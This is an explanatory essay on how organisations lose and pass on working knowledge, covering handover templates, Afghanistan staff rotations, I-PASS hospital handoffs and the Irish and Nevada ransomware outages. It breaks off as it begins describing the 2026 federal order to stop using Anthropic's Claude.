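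In towns where the party in power changed, municipal schools replaced more of their staff, including head teachers and classroom teachers. Test scores in those schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower than in towns where the party had narrowly stayed in power. A fall of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 47th or 48th percentile, which is small for one child but substantial across a town's schools. There was no such fall at schools in the same towns that the mayor did not control, so it is unlikely that a local problem such as a recession both made the party lose the election and lowered the scores.

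The result fits the idea that experienced staff have knowledge their replacements lack, but it does not prove it. A change of party can also disrupt a school by interrupting its programs, lowering morale or bringing in people chosen for their loyalty. The study also did not measure what departing staff wrote down, so its figures do not distinguish head teachers who left their successors full notes from those who left none.

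Guillermo Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, studied the earlier period between a mayor's defeat and the day the winner takes office. Brazilian towns vote in October, and new mayors start on 1 January. Toral also compared narrow defeats with narrow victories, using administrative records of municipal employees and health services. Mayors who had just lost dismissed more temporary workers and hired more permanent civil servants, and their towns' delivery of health care fell before the winners took office.

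Toral did not test documentation either, but services began to decline while the old mayor was still in office, so the new mayor's inexperience cannot have caused the decline. A better handover file would not have prevented it, and the clinic workers who lost their jobs in November were among the people who would have had to write one.

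## Desk manuals and handover notes for the next person in the job

Desk manuals are the handover files closest to the work, and the Brazilian clinic workers who lost their jobs in November would have had to write them. A desk manual needs more procedure than a briefing book because its reader often joins an office where nobody else has done the job. Yet the templates that agencies give departing staff have little room for procedure and deal mostly with people and unfinished work.

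### Two American templates, field by field

The U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) ran much of the country's foreign aid until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. Its officers moved between countries every few years, and its *Handover Memo Template* (2023) gave them a four-part form to adapt to their own jobs.

In the first part, officers list what they plan to finish before they leave. They gather the organization chart, staff directory, calendars and approval trackers, upload the documents for each activity they oversee, and give the office assistant a list of the paper files. They also name their key contacts, schedule introductory meetings, and update the budget tables for the grants and contracts they have a role in.

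The second part covers the successor's priorities. The departing officer first names a colleague who will fill in, and states how many weeks the successor will have for training while that colleague continues to cover the job. This is realistic because it allows for a gap between officers. The officer then lists each team member's role and transfers ownership of the country strategy files to someone who is staying.

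The third part, on how work will be covered after an officer leaves, is the most like a set of procedures. For each task, officers describe what they normally do, name a colleague who can help, and give a time frame. USAID suggests that they also explain where the task comes from and what will happen if nobody does it. The explanation of what will happen may be the most useful entry in the template, because a newcomer without time for every task has to decide which ones to leave undone.

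But a table row has no space for the steps of a task. An officer might write that the clinic contractor's invoice arrives on the 10th, that the contractor stops work if payment is late, and that Maria in finance can help. The successor would know that the invoice mattered and whom to ask, but not which charges to question. In the fourth part, officers describe how team and agency priorities are changing, how those changes have affected their work, and what they recommend.

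The Forest Service, which manages the national forests, has a narrower template. The U.S. Forest Service's *Transition of Agency Personnel During Important Planning Processes* is for leaders who work with local governments, tribes and community groups, often on the basis of informal understandings. The agency says the memo is not a full list of projects. It covers five areas:

- current partnerships, especially those with no written agreement that the successor could look up;
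- commitments and schedules, including informal promises of time, money or staff;
- working habits, such as regular meetings and how often partners expect to hear from the agency;
- contacts, including people whom the leader rarely calls but may one day need;
- a plan for getting to know the community, with its regular events and social gatherings.

The entry on commitments is probably the most valuable. If a forest supervisor promised a county at a public meeting that a road would stay open until autumn, there may be no other record of the promise, and the successor could break it without knowing. The Forest Service encourages leaders to write this entry with their partners and have the partners sign it, which also protects the successor if the departing leader misremembers a promise.

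### How much of the job a template covers

UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency, recommends a similar note for staff who finish an emergency mission. The note starts with the duties the person actually performed, since these may differ from the job description. The table sorts the contents of all three documents by kind of knowledge.

| Kind of knowledge | USAID | U.S. Forest Service | UNHCR |
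|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Usual tasks, their origin, and the cost of leaving them undone | Meeting routines and communication habits | Actual duties, recurring meetings, reports and deadlines |
| Unfinished business | Work awaiting the successor; grants and contracts; changing priorities | Promises and schedules agreed with partners | Projects in progress, with their status and problems |
| Relationships | Contacts, introductions and a list of the team | History of each partnership; contacts; plan for meeting the community | Outside contacts, with a brief assessment of each |
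| Where things are | Shared folders, paper files, trackers | References to formal agreements | Folder of key documents; signed originals |

Most of the entries in the first row cover what a newcomer has to do and when, but not how to do it. Like the notes for a consular desk, they suit a reader who already has the professional training.

Military offices have their own version, which American service members call a continuity book or turnover binder. A typical binder holds standing instructions, a calendar of recurring reports, a contact list and the open tasks. Each person in the post updates it and passes it on, so it can contain more procedure than the civilian templates, and nobody should have to start one from nothing in their last week. But its quality depends heavily on the office's habits.

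### Why the files are often poor

Departing staff have little reason to write a good handover file, because they are busy with moving house and preparing for a new job, and their successor will get most of the benefit. UNHCR therefore advises staff to save important documents in a dedicated folder as part of their regular work, so that the file is nearly ready when they leave. It also tells them to brief the successor before they go, because experience shows that people lose the time and inclination once they are back in their regular jobs.

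USAID's *Help! One of My Colleagues is Leaving* offered staff a choice between a tracker they could update throughout a posting and a quicker handover note for people with less time. The tracker is better in principle, but an officer who has gone two years without keeping one can only write the note.

Making the file compulsory helps only if somebody checks it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has tied the file to the annual performance review. Anyone who has served more than a year must have a handover note and update it every year, and supervisors confirm this at the review. Ram Babu Nepal, who recommended a standard note after evaluating the organization in 2005 and 2006, described the rule in KM4Dev's *Job handover* (2012), a discussion among people who manage knowledge in development agencies. Nepal thought the changes had done a great deal to prevent the loss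 of knowledge but could be improved. Nepal had proposed the changes and gave no figures, but the annual check does address the problem of files written at the last minute.

Elsewhere in the United Nations, the rules have been weaker. In 2008 the UN's internal auditors, the Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS), studied how the Secretariat's departments learned from experience. Peacekeeping had the most organized system, with templates for five kinds of report, including the handover note. But according to OIOS's *Thematic Evaluation of "Lessons learned"* (2008), none of the departments that required such reports had a system to make sure staff completed them. This concerned the auditors because some departments expected to lose more than 40 percent of their staff to retirement within five years. Eight years later, the UN's Joint Inspection Unit found no visible sign that the Secretariat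 as a whole had carried out OIOS's recommendations on managing knowledge, though it praised the peacekeeping departments' policy as an exception (JIU 2016).

Handover notes also leave out frank opinions. A successor would like to know that one contractor exaggerates and that a deputy cannot work with the finance office. USAID told its officers to put the strengths and weaknesses of team members in a separate, password-protected file, where they could also include staff evaluations. This was a sensible way to protect colleagues, but the successor had to know that the file existed and get the password. The public can also request federal memos, although the exemptions for personal privacy and internal deliberation would cover some of their contents.

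The Forest Service's preference for openness makes candor even harder. It expects departing leaders to send the memo to their staff and partners, and lets them post it on the forest's website if the public is interested. A leader is unlikely to write in such a memo that a county commissioner breaks promises, but can say so during the on-site visit that the agency also expects the successor to make.

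Sometimes nobody is there to receive the file. Juliana Caicedo of Canada's development agency, who started the discussion on KM4Dev, said that vacant posts and badly timed moves prevent the face-to-face meeting at which people share what they hesitate to write down. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had this problem in 2019, when it first ran a centrally managed program for moving staff between duty stations. The program reassigned 51 people but left 54 posts unfilled, which UNESCO then had to advertise in the ordinary way. *Evaluation of the First Managed Mobility Programme* (Ibarguen and Wanat, 2020) reports that ordinary vacancies at UNESCO already lasted about six months on average. By the time a successor reads a handover note that old, some of its deadlines have passed.

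It is hard to find out whether people who receive a handover note find it useful. OIOS surveyed a random sample of 858 Secretariat staff, and 90 percent of the 326 who replied said that lessons learned had influenced their work. But "lessons learned" covered everything from formal evaluations to a colleague's advice, so this is weak evidence about handover notes. The interviews are slightly more informative. Of the learning activities that peacekeeping's best practices section organized, staff most valued the "communities of practice", electronic networks in which people with similar jobs put questions to each other. These had 1,451 members, who had exchanged 786 queries and replies in a little over two years. Staff seem to have preferred asking a colleague to consulting a document that might not answer their question.

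### The "annual lobotomy" in Afghanistan

The American reconstruction of Afghanistan is the best-documented case of what happens when nearly everybody changes jobs every year. Between 2001 and 2021, about 832,000 American soldiers and thousands of civilian employees served there, and most stayed a year or less. John Sopko, who audited the work as Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), called the yearly loss of institutional memory an "annual lobotomy". In a speech that SIGAR (2018) published, he quoted the remark "We have one year's experience twelve times over", which John Paul Vann, an American adviser in Vietnam, had made about the war there.

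Senior people changed almost as fast as junior ones. By February 2020 Sopko had been in the job for about eight years and was working with his fifth American ambassador, sixth commanding general and eighth head of the command that trained Afghan forces. About 80 percent of the embassy's staff left each summer, Sopko said in the Washington Examiner's *War auditor compares Afghan policy to 'lobotomy'* (2020). A newcomer in September had few colleagues to ask about what had happened in the spring. Sopko (2020) told Congress that new arrivals knew little or nothing about what their predecessors were doing, what problems they had faced or what had worked.

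In 2013, new staff at the command that equipped the Afghan forces requested $195.2 million for military cargo trucks without knowing that their predecessors had made an identical request, which the White House and the National Security Council had already approved. They were under pressure to spend the money quickly, so they bought the trucks, which the Afghan government did not need. SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) reports a similar case from 2016, when another group requested ammunition that their predecessors had judged unnecessary.

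One line in a handover note's list of pending orders could have prevented both mistakes, and the reader would have needed no special skill to understand it. SIGAR doesn't say whether the departing staff left such a list.

Other losses were harder to prevent with handover notes. A contractor's project manager told SIGAR that a new official overseeing a contract took three or four months to learn its details. Another described three officials in a row who each wanted something different, so the monthly report ranged from three pages to more than 1,000. A note recording one official's preferences would not have made the next one share them. Overseeing contracts also required training and certification, which few of the temporary staff outside Kabul had and a handover file could not provide.

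Training the Afghan forces depended even more on people. Between 2003 and 2009, eight National Guard units took turns leading the training of the Afghan army. Army Times' *Why 20 years wasn't enough to train the Afghan army to win* (2023) reports that the headquarters staff of combat brigades and divisions often served as improvised trainers for nine months at a time, and that teams seldom gave their successors a thorough handover. New advisers generally needed several months to win their Afghan counterparts' trust, which left perhaps six to nine months of useful work. The coalition coined the term "mentor fatigue" for how the Afghans felt about this.

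The newcomers were not always eager to learn from their predecessors either. Some departing units offered to explain their procedures, but most incoming units preferred their own, even when these contradicted what the Afghans had just learned. Special operations advisers called the result "advisor fratricide". Ronald Neumann, a former ambassador to Afghanistan, saw a tendency among Americans in general, and certainly in the military, to redesign things on arrival. Units with one-year tours also had to show progress quickly, and continuing another unit's project did not look impressive.

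SIGAR found that the government never solved the problem in two decades. As late as 2017, the military had no institutionalized way to ensure that departing staff had time to hand over, so any continuity books depended on the people who kept them. SIGAR proposed that agencies consider requiring every departing employee to write a detailed exit memo, storing the memos in a searchable database, and requiring replacements to read them. USAID replied that it already had a handover template, but using it was "encouraged but not required" until a new policy came out.

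The proposal is sensible, particularly the part about readers, but SIGAR's evidence does not show how much it would have helped. The 2024 study draws on earlier SIGAR work, documents and more than 30 interviews, and does not compare offices that left good notes with offices that left none. SIGAR also doubts that longer tours alone would have helped. The security analyst Jonathan Schroden told its researchers about a handful of civilians who had advised NATO's headquarters in Kabul for seven years or more. They knew the country well, but newcomers took their caution for pessimism and nobody listened to them. SIGAR acknowledges, too, that some of the goals may have been impossible whoever was in the job.

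### The best-measured handover: I-PASS in hospitals

Hospitals can measure handovers much better than armies can, because doctors hand over patients every day and researchers can count the errors that follow. The riskiest moment is often the start of the night shift. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* explains that the night doctor becomes responsible for many patients, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision from senior doctors.

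The pediatrician Amy Starmer and colleagues developed a method called I-PASS to make these handovers more reliable. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (which includes planning for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver. Suppose a child is in hospital with severe asthma. The day doctor first says that the child could get worse overnight, then summarizes why the child was admitted and which treatments have been tried. The action list might include checking the child's oxygen level at midnight, and the contingency plan would give the level at which the night doctor should change the treatment and call intensive care. The night doctor then repeats the main points in their own words, and the day doctor corrects any misunderstanding.

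The USAID, Forest Service and UNHCR documents have no real equivalent of the last two steps. None has a field for what to do if a particular thing goes wrong, although such a field is a compact way to pass on some of an experienced person's judgment. They also don't have the successor repeat the plan back, so an author who leaves something unclear may never find out.

Starmer's team introduced the method in nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada and compared errors in 10,740 admissions before and after the change. They published the results in 2014.

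| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | down 23% |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 | down 30% |
| Harm that doctors could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 | no significant change |

These are large improvements for a change in how people talk and write, and the spoken handover took no longer than before. Because the study compared the same hospitals at two times, something else that changed in between could explain the improvements. The last row makes this less likely, since healthier patients or better nursing might have reduced unpreventable harm as well. However, three of the nine sites had no significant fall in errors.

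It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the written form. The hospitals adopted a whole program, in which doctors attended training, senior staff observed handovers and gave feedback, and a publicity campaign promoted the method. Doctors also changed their spoken handovers. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* attributes the fall in errors to the method combined with the rest of the program. An agency that copied only the form would have no good reason to expect the same results.

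I-PASS has since spread widely. In 2023 Starmer's team reported that harmful events connected with handovers fell by 47 percent across 32 hospitals. Clinicians reported these events themselves, so the figure is weaker evidence than the 2014 error counts. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports that every element of the handover improved after doctors at a Sudanese teaching hospital with few resources adopted the method.

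Staff do not always keep using the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies this as the method's most obvious limitation, and cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic form raised trainees' compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. A well-designed form can evidently help people who already use the method.

Better handovers do not always lead to a measurable improvement for patients, though. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers from before the intervention and up to 18 months after it. Eight of the nine targeted elements improved, and the improvement lasted. But they found no significant difference in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections. These complications may be too rare, or depend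 too little on handovers, for a study of this size to detect a benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to judge handover files by how complete they are.

I-PASS applies only partly to government work. The night doctor is already a doctor and works in the same hospital as the day doctor, with the same drugs, computers and legal authority. The night doctor lacks only recent information about particular patients, which the handover supplies, and is responsible for them only until the day staff return in the morning. The trial is good evidence about passing unfinished business to people who can already do the work. It does not show that a file can teach the work itself, because the people receiving the handovers were already doctors. Even for doctors some doubt remains, because most of the early evidence concerns trainees, and the urban hospital pilot left open whether the method would last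 among more experienced physicians.

### What overlap adds to a written file

If the departing and incoming job holders overlap, they can do together what the newcomer would otherwise have to do alone with a file. Philippe Hermant, another contributor to KM4Dev, described a handover that lasts at least a month. They go over the scope of the job in the first week, study the details in the second without doing any of the work, and do the job together in the third. In the fourth week, the newcomer works independently and the departing person steps in only for emergencies.

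American army units use a similar practice when one replaces another, which soldiers call a "left-seat, right-seat ride". The newcomers first watch the outgoing unit do the job, then do it themselves while the outgoing unit watches. This second half and Hermant's fourth week both come close to a takeover exercise. If the newcomer cannot find a file or does not know how to approve a payment, both people find out while there is still time to fix the problem and correct the notes.

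An overlap also lets the newcomer ask questions. Experienced people leave things out of their notes because they no longer notice that they know them. One participant in the KM4Dev discussion, Liz McLean, recommended that the successor ask open-ended questions to bring out unstated assumptions. Another, Jayalakshmi Chittoor, would let incoming staff, rather than the person leaving, decide which questions matter. With a written template, however, the author chooses what to include before anyone has asked anything.

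Personal introductions are even harder to replace with written notes. A contact list gives the successor a telephone number, but a local official may speak frankly only to someone introduced by a person they trust. UNHCR advises departing staff to take the successor to meet their counterparts when possible, because meeting in person usually builds rapport and trust more effectively. If the two staff members do not overlap in the job, it suggests that the departing one tell those counterparts about the successor in advance and ask them to help.

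Overlap can also have drawbacks. The departing person may pass on bad habits or discourage a newcomer who has noticed that something is wrong. Several people in the KM4Dev discussion valued the fresh ideas that newcomers bring from earlier jobs. Neumann similarly noted that longer tours in Afghanistan would have brought more continuity to the campaign plan whether or not the plan was right.

Most of this rests on practical experience and common sense, because the measured evidence does not separate the effect of overlap with a predecessor from that of written files. The I-PASS hospitals improved spoken and written handovers together, and many American teams in Afghanistan had neither a good file nor a proper overlap. A fair test would give some successors in similar posts a file alone and others the same file with two weeks of overlap, then count mistakes and measure how long each person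 took to work independently. The duplicate truck order suggests that a file may be enough when the successor lacks a simple fact, but the case for overlap is much stronger when the successor lacks practice or trust.

UNESCO's experience shows why agencies often do without a handover. Staff learned of their new postings in July 2019 and had to start by October, which left little time for one. Ibarguen and Wanat judged a handover especially necessary in field offices, where the newcomer has to meet government officials and partners. They could not measure the damage because some people had not yet moved when they did their research. Some senior managers thought the reassignment program had little or no effect on the work. Ibarguen and Wanat recommended a mandatory handover, ideally face to face, or at least an online meeting to discuss a written note.

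Outgoing and incoming staff can also meet as a group. In 2023 USAID held a workshop for its incoming and outgoing officers in Ukraine, where they could discuss the work with each other and with staff from Washington. One event for a whole office is easier to arrange than a month's overlap for every post, but it gives new officers no chance to do the job under supervision.

UNESCO's management accepted the recommendation and promised a standard process with templates. It would monitor whether staff completed their handovers, but staff and their managers would be responsible for the quality. Visits to the new duty station before the move would depend on funding.

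## When computer systems fail and staff take the work back by hand

Most handovers come with some notice, but a computer system can fail without any. The staff who relied on it must then do its work themselves, using only their memory and any written fallback procedures. A long outage is therefore the closest existing test of whether people can take automated work back. Continuity exercises are a weaker test because the organizers choose the date, and most of the checks that federal rules require are of equipment. Hurricane Katrina was a different case because the National Finance Center's staff took their data tapes to working computers in another city.

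Staff can wait out a computer failure of an hour or two, but after a few days they have to either find another way to do the work or stop. Ransomware attacks, in which attackers use software to encrypt an organization's files and then demand money to unlock them, disrupted Ireland's health service for weeks in 2021 and Nevada's state government for weeks in 2025.

### Ireland's health service loses its computers

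The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services through 54 acute hospitals and a network of community services. The HSE and the organizations it funds have about 130,000 staff. At about one in the morning on 14 May 2021, attackers set off a program called Conti. HSE managers estimated that it encrypted about 80 percent of the HSE's computer environment. To contain the attack, the HSE switched off all its systems and disconnected the national health network from the internet.

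The fullest account is PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), an independent review that the HSE's board commissioned. The reviewers interviewed more than 190 people and looked closely at nine hospitals and two community health organizations.

Staff lost the systems for patient records, laboratory tests and medical images, as well as email, networked telephones, payroll and purchasing. That morning 31 of the 54 hospitals canceled at least some services, and the HSE told providers to concentrate on emergency, urgent and time-critical care. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centers. But emergency care continued, the ambulance service was unaffected, and the COVID-19 vaccination program lost its online system for only a few hours.

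The damage depended heavily on how much each service relied on computers. Community services needed little apart from email and generally coped better than hospitals, though their primary care staff could not see appointment lists or patients' histories. PwC concluded that the services best equipped for a long outage were arguably those that still kept paper records. It did not recommend staying with paper, but its finding suggests that an office has less to fall back on in an outage as it automates more of its work.

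### What staff did on paper

Some hospitals had prepared manual methods for particular tasks, and clinicians in some places had rehearsed switching to paper. For laboratory tests, staff wrote requests by hand and carried them to the laboratory, where someone entered them manually. The results came back in much the same way.

Four maternity hospitals shared an electronic record system and switched to paper charts when it failed. Their plans covered a short interruption, such as a software upgrade, but not one that lasted for weeks. Midwives could record that day's care on a blank chart, but it contained nothing about the patient's history, so the risk to patients grew as the outage went on.

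Elsewhere staff had to improvise. They tracked hospital beds on whiteboards and in spreadsheets on unconnected laptops, and issued temporary record numbers to patients whose files they could not find. COVID-19 testing centers adapted a separate email service to make appointments. Hospitals could not open the treatment plans of some cancer patients who were midway through radiotherapy, so they used private clinics to take new scans and start planning again. Managers and clinicians kept in touch through WhatsApp, text messages and personal email accounts, which the HSE specially permitted.

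These methods kept a basic service going, but they did not always work. One hospital could not see its appointments and did not know how to deal with patients unless they brought their appointment letters. Some hospitals told patients to come in unless they heard otherwise, while others told them to stay at home unless asked to come. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

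It is hard to tell how common such mistakes were. PwC judged that handwritten laboratory forms made delays and errors more likely, which is plausible because more people handled each request, but its review gives no error rate or average delay. PwC also found too little data to identify the effect on patients clearly, partly because of the backlog of paper records and partly because COVID-19 and staff shortages were disrupting care at the same time. An outage can remove the records researchers need to measure its harm, whereas the I-PASS trial had usable records throughout.

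On 21 May, a week after the attack, doctors, nurses and midwives received clinical indemnity, which protects them if a patient sues. The timing suggests that nobody had settled beforehand who would be liable for mistakes staff made while working without the usual records.

### Four months to recover

Many of those involved at first expected the disruption to last days or weeks. The HSE refused to pay a ransom, but on 20 May the attackers posted a key that unlocked the files. Even with the key, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications by 14 June. By 21 September it had recovered all its servers and 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Without the key, it would probably have taken much longer to recover and lost a good deal of data, because it copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

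Part of the delay came from not knowing what to restore first. The HSE had no ready list of its most important clinical systems, so technical teams had to build one during the emergency. In the first week they worked mainly from a list linked to the HSE's status as an operator of essential services under European cybersecurity law. It was the eleventh day before managers formally adopted the aim of restoring the systems that supported patient care.

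Technicians also reported some systems as restored when no one could use them yet, because those systems depended on others that were still down. For example, staff could not get into the main patient administration system until technicians had repaired two underlying systems, which took more than two weeks. A business process analysis should reveal such dependencies in advance.

When the computers came back, staff had to enter weeks of paper records, and some organizations hired extra people to do it. Many of the improvised methods had not allowed for this step, so the records were likely to include duplicates, gaps and errors that would need investigating. The HSE was still reconciling them when the review came out in December. American agencies face the same second handover in reconstitution, except that here the records went back to a database rather than to people who could ask a nurse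 what an unclear note meant.

### What the reviewers found in the plans

The HSE had many emergency plans, but they covered events such as storms, epidemics, serious accidents and terrorist attacks. Such events send more patients to hospital, and the plans assumed that hospitals would still have their computers and buildings. Nobody had planned for the complete loss of the computers, an omission that one person described to PwC as "a failure of imagination".

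The HSE had adopted a continuity policy in 2016 but had no structure for carrying it out or checking progress. None of the hospitals and community organizations in the sample could show a formal continuity policy of its own, and none had done a standard impact analysis, which would have identified their critical work and how long each part could stop. As a result, staff spent the first days of the crisis compiling telephone lists, equipment registers and lists of priorities. Where written recovery instructions existed, staff often could not reach them because nobody had kept a printed copy.

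The reviewers praised the staff, who drew on what they had learned during COVID-19. The national crisis team met at 8:30 on the morning of the attack, less than six hours after hospitals began reporting encrypted systems. But the pandemic had already exhausted many staff, and managers introduced rotas for the people running the response because they were worried about burnout. The reviewers also argued that constant emergencies had made the HSE overconfident, because its people were used to coping and saw less need to prepare.

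PwC recommended fallback methods that could last through a long outage, continuity plans in both printed and electronic form, and yearly exercises that include the loss of critical systems. These proposals are sensible, but there is limited evidence of how much they would help. The reviewers found that fallback methods worked much better at some sites than at others, but did not test whether the sites with better documents had fewer problems. Even a hospital they considered well prepared had not done an impact analysis.

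### Nevada: 60 agencies and 28 days

On 24 August 2025 Nevada's technology staff discovered that ransomware had disabled many of the state's systems. The attack affected services at more than 60 agencies, and the state took about 28 days to restore them, according to a public briefing by the Nevada Governor's Technology Office (2026). The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*, which draws on the state's after-action report, traces the intrusion to 14 May, when an employee downloaded a fake version of a common administration tool.

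Nevada refused to pay a ransom. It had arranged contracts with outside specialists in advance, so they could start work within hours, whereas the HSE spent significant time explaining its organization to the firms it brought in. The advance contracts probably helped Nevada recover faster, but the two cases differ too much in scale for the gap between Nevada's 28 days and the HSE's four months to prove it.

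Nevada state offices stopped serving people in person on 25 August, according to the governor's office (*State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues*, 2025). The technology office's briefing does not list what happened to each service, so the table combines news reports from the time by the Las Vegas Review-Journal, The Washington Times (2025), The Nevada Independent and Carson Now.

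| What happened | Examples |
|---|---|
| The service kept running | 911 calls, highway patrol dispatch, state payroll, unemployment claims |
| Staff did it on paper or face to face | Medicaid applications, agricultural inspections, teacher licenses |
| The service stopped for a time | Most motor vehicle services, background checks, the sex offender registry database, online filing of two business taxes |

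Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, illustrates the middle row. The state continued to process benefits, but people could not apply online and had to use paper forms. By 3 September they had submitted more than 1,200 applications in person, The Nevada Independent reported, though that count does not measure how quickly staff decided them. The governor, Joe Lombardo, said that health and social service systems had remained available throughout the attack, according to 2 News (2025), but this was true only for people who could get to an office.

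Inspectors at the agriculture department used paper and mobile hotspots. This was presumably slower, but an inspector can look at a farm and write down the result without the state network. An examiner doing a background check, however, needs to know whether a particular person has a disqualifying record. If the answer is in a database that nobody can reach, the examiner can't get it through skill or by following a written procedure.

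The checks therefore stopped. Licensed gun dealers must run one on each buyer, so new purchasers could not properly buy guns, Lombardo told reporters. Employers such as medical facilities could not complete the checks they needed to hire staff, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Meny (2025) announced in *State Restores Brady Firearms Background Check System* that firearm checks had resumed at 8 a.m. on 14 September, three weeks after the attack. The delay also affected many people who were not buying guns. A gun shop owner in Fallon said that most of her fingerprint customers, including teachers, nurses and contractors, needed their scans for jobs or licenses, according to The Fallon Post's *Cyberattack Curbs Fingerprint Processing Across Nevada*.

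Reopening an office did not always restore its full service either. 2 News reported on 8 September that the Department of Motor Vehicles had become "100% fully operational" the previous Friday but was still having trouble issuing first-time IDs. As in Ireland, managers could reasonably consider a system restored while some customers still could not get the service they came for.

The full cost is unclear. Insurance paid $1.3 million, but a security executive in Las Vegas told the San Mateo Daily Journal that this sounded low and might not include the economic cost of the long outage in state services. The state's bill for computer repairs would not include, for instance, three weeks' pay lost by a nurse waiting for a fingerprint check.

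The Nevada Governor's Technology Office lists "Practice beats paper" among its main lessons and says that plans work when teams rehearse them together. The National Finance Center's experience was similar, but both organizations were judging their own performance. Nevada's lesson is also mainly about the teams that repair computers. The office's planned improvements include stronger log-in security, better inventories, more exercises and clearer authority to make decisions. They do not include manual procedures for agencies whose systems fail, although the agencies may be writing their own.

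### Four causes of trouble, and which ones documents can cure

Manual work ran into difficulty in these two outages for four main reasons. Some offices had no fallback procedure, some kept theirs on the failed system, some had staff who had never done the work by hand, and some had too few people for the volume. An agency can have all four problems at once, and fixing one may only reveal another.

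An agency can fix a missing procedure by writing one, if somebody anticipates the situation. The Irish hospital that could not see its appointments needed an instruction to print the next few days' list every evening, and a rule for patients who were not on it. Staff in Ireland and Nevada often knew what to do but lacked the information they needed, so a good fallback procedure has to specify which data to copy, how often, and where to keep the copies. Copying every criminal record in a background check system would be impractical, and some work will have to stop whatever the procedure says.

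A procedure that staff cannot open is the easiest problem to fix, because the agency can print it or store it on a device that works without the network. Someone still has to replace old copies, and staff have to know where to find the current ones. Yet the HSE, with a budget of nearly €22 billion, often lacked printed copies when it needed them, probably because nobody had imagined losing every computer at once.

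Documents are much less help to staff who have never done the work by hand. An internal Irish review, cited by PwC, found that some clinical and other staff had never worked with paper records and risked missing important information because the format was unfamiliar. Community staff who already used paper charts adapted quickly. A clear form with a short guide would help, but a nurse also needs practice to find a drug allergy quickly in a thick folder. This problem is likely to grow as employees who remember the old methods retire, and an agency could miss it if it checked only that the procedure was up to date.

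The evidence about staff shortages is less direct, because neither the Irish review nor the Nevada briefing compares the number of staff available with the number needed. But Irish hospitals had to use runners to carry samples and results, and some hired people to type up the paper records afterward. A computer can send a thousand test results in the time a runner takes to carry a handful down a corridor. Better instructions might save the runner a few minutes, but they cannot make carrying results by hand as fast as sending them by computer.

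A document can still help by reducing the amount of work. The HSE instructed staff to concentrate on emergency, urgent and time-critical care, which meant postponing other care. An agency could write such a rule in advance, listing the order in which to drop services and naming the official who can approve it. It could also estimate how many people it would need for the remaining work, though it would then have to find and train them.

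### What these staff had that newcomers would lack

The Irish and Nevada staff knew the service and expected the computers to come back, which gave them two large advantages over a group that had to take over an unfamiliar function.

Irish doctors had always decided which patients needed an operation and what a test result meant. The computers stored and moved information, so staff mostly had to take back clerical work. Even those who had never used a paper chart knew how to look after a patient. If a system had also been making the decisions, staff would have had to relearn how to make them, possibly without anyone who had made them recently.

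It was reasonable to postpone work because staff expected the computers to come back. Hospitals canceled appointments that they could reschedule. Nevada's motor vehicle department promised to honor canceled appointments during the two weeks after it reopened, The Washington Times reported. Staff could also tolerate whiteboards, personal email and exhausting shifts because they thought these were temporary. If an agency had given up a system for good, the same people would have had to clear the backlog of canceled appointments by hand while new cases kept arriving.

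## The 2026 order to remove Claude from federal agencies

On Friday, 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He meant the change to be permanent, whereas the Irish and Nevada staff were waiting for their computers to come back. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and would not give a supplier a veto.

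The order tested how well agencies could stop using an AI system at short notice. Most gave the work to another company's model, so the case provides a good deal of evidence about changing suppliers but very little about people resuming the work themselves.

### What Trump ordered

Trump gave the order in a social media post, and reporters disagreed about the deadline. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, wrote that most agencies had to stop immediately but the Pentagon had six months. Ma (2026), in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, also described the phase-out as the Pentagon's but quoted Trump's broader wording. According to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026), the six-month period also applied to other agencies that used the products. According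 to Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump's directive*, the period applied to the whole government.

The full text of the post appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Trump told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use" of the technology, but allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War who are using Anthropic's products". (The Department of War is his administration's name for the Defense Department.) The plural "Agencies" means that the phase-out cannot have been for the Pentagon alone. But Trump did not explain which other agencies qualified, so an agency where a few dozen people used Claude could not tell whether it had six months or had to stop immediately.

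About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. He gave his own department up to six months to switch to another service. Nearly three weeks after Trump's post, various agencies still had no formal guidance, according to The Hill's *'Nobody really knows:' Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026), so each agency chose its own pace for removing Claude.

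### What Claude was doing

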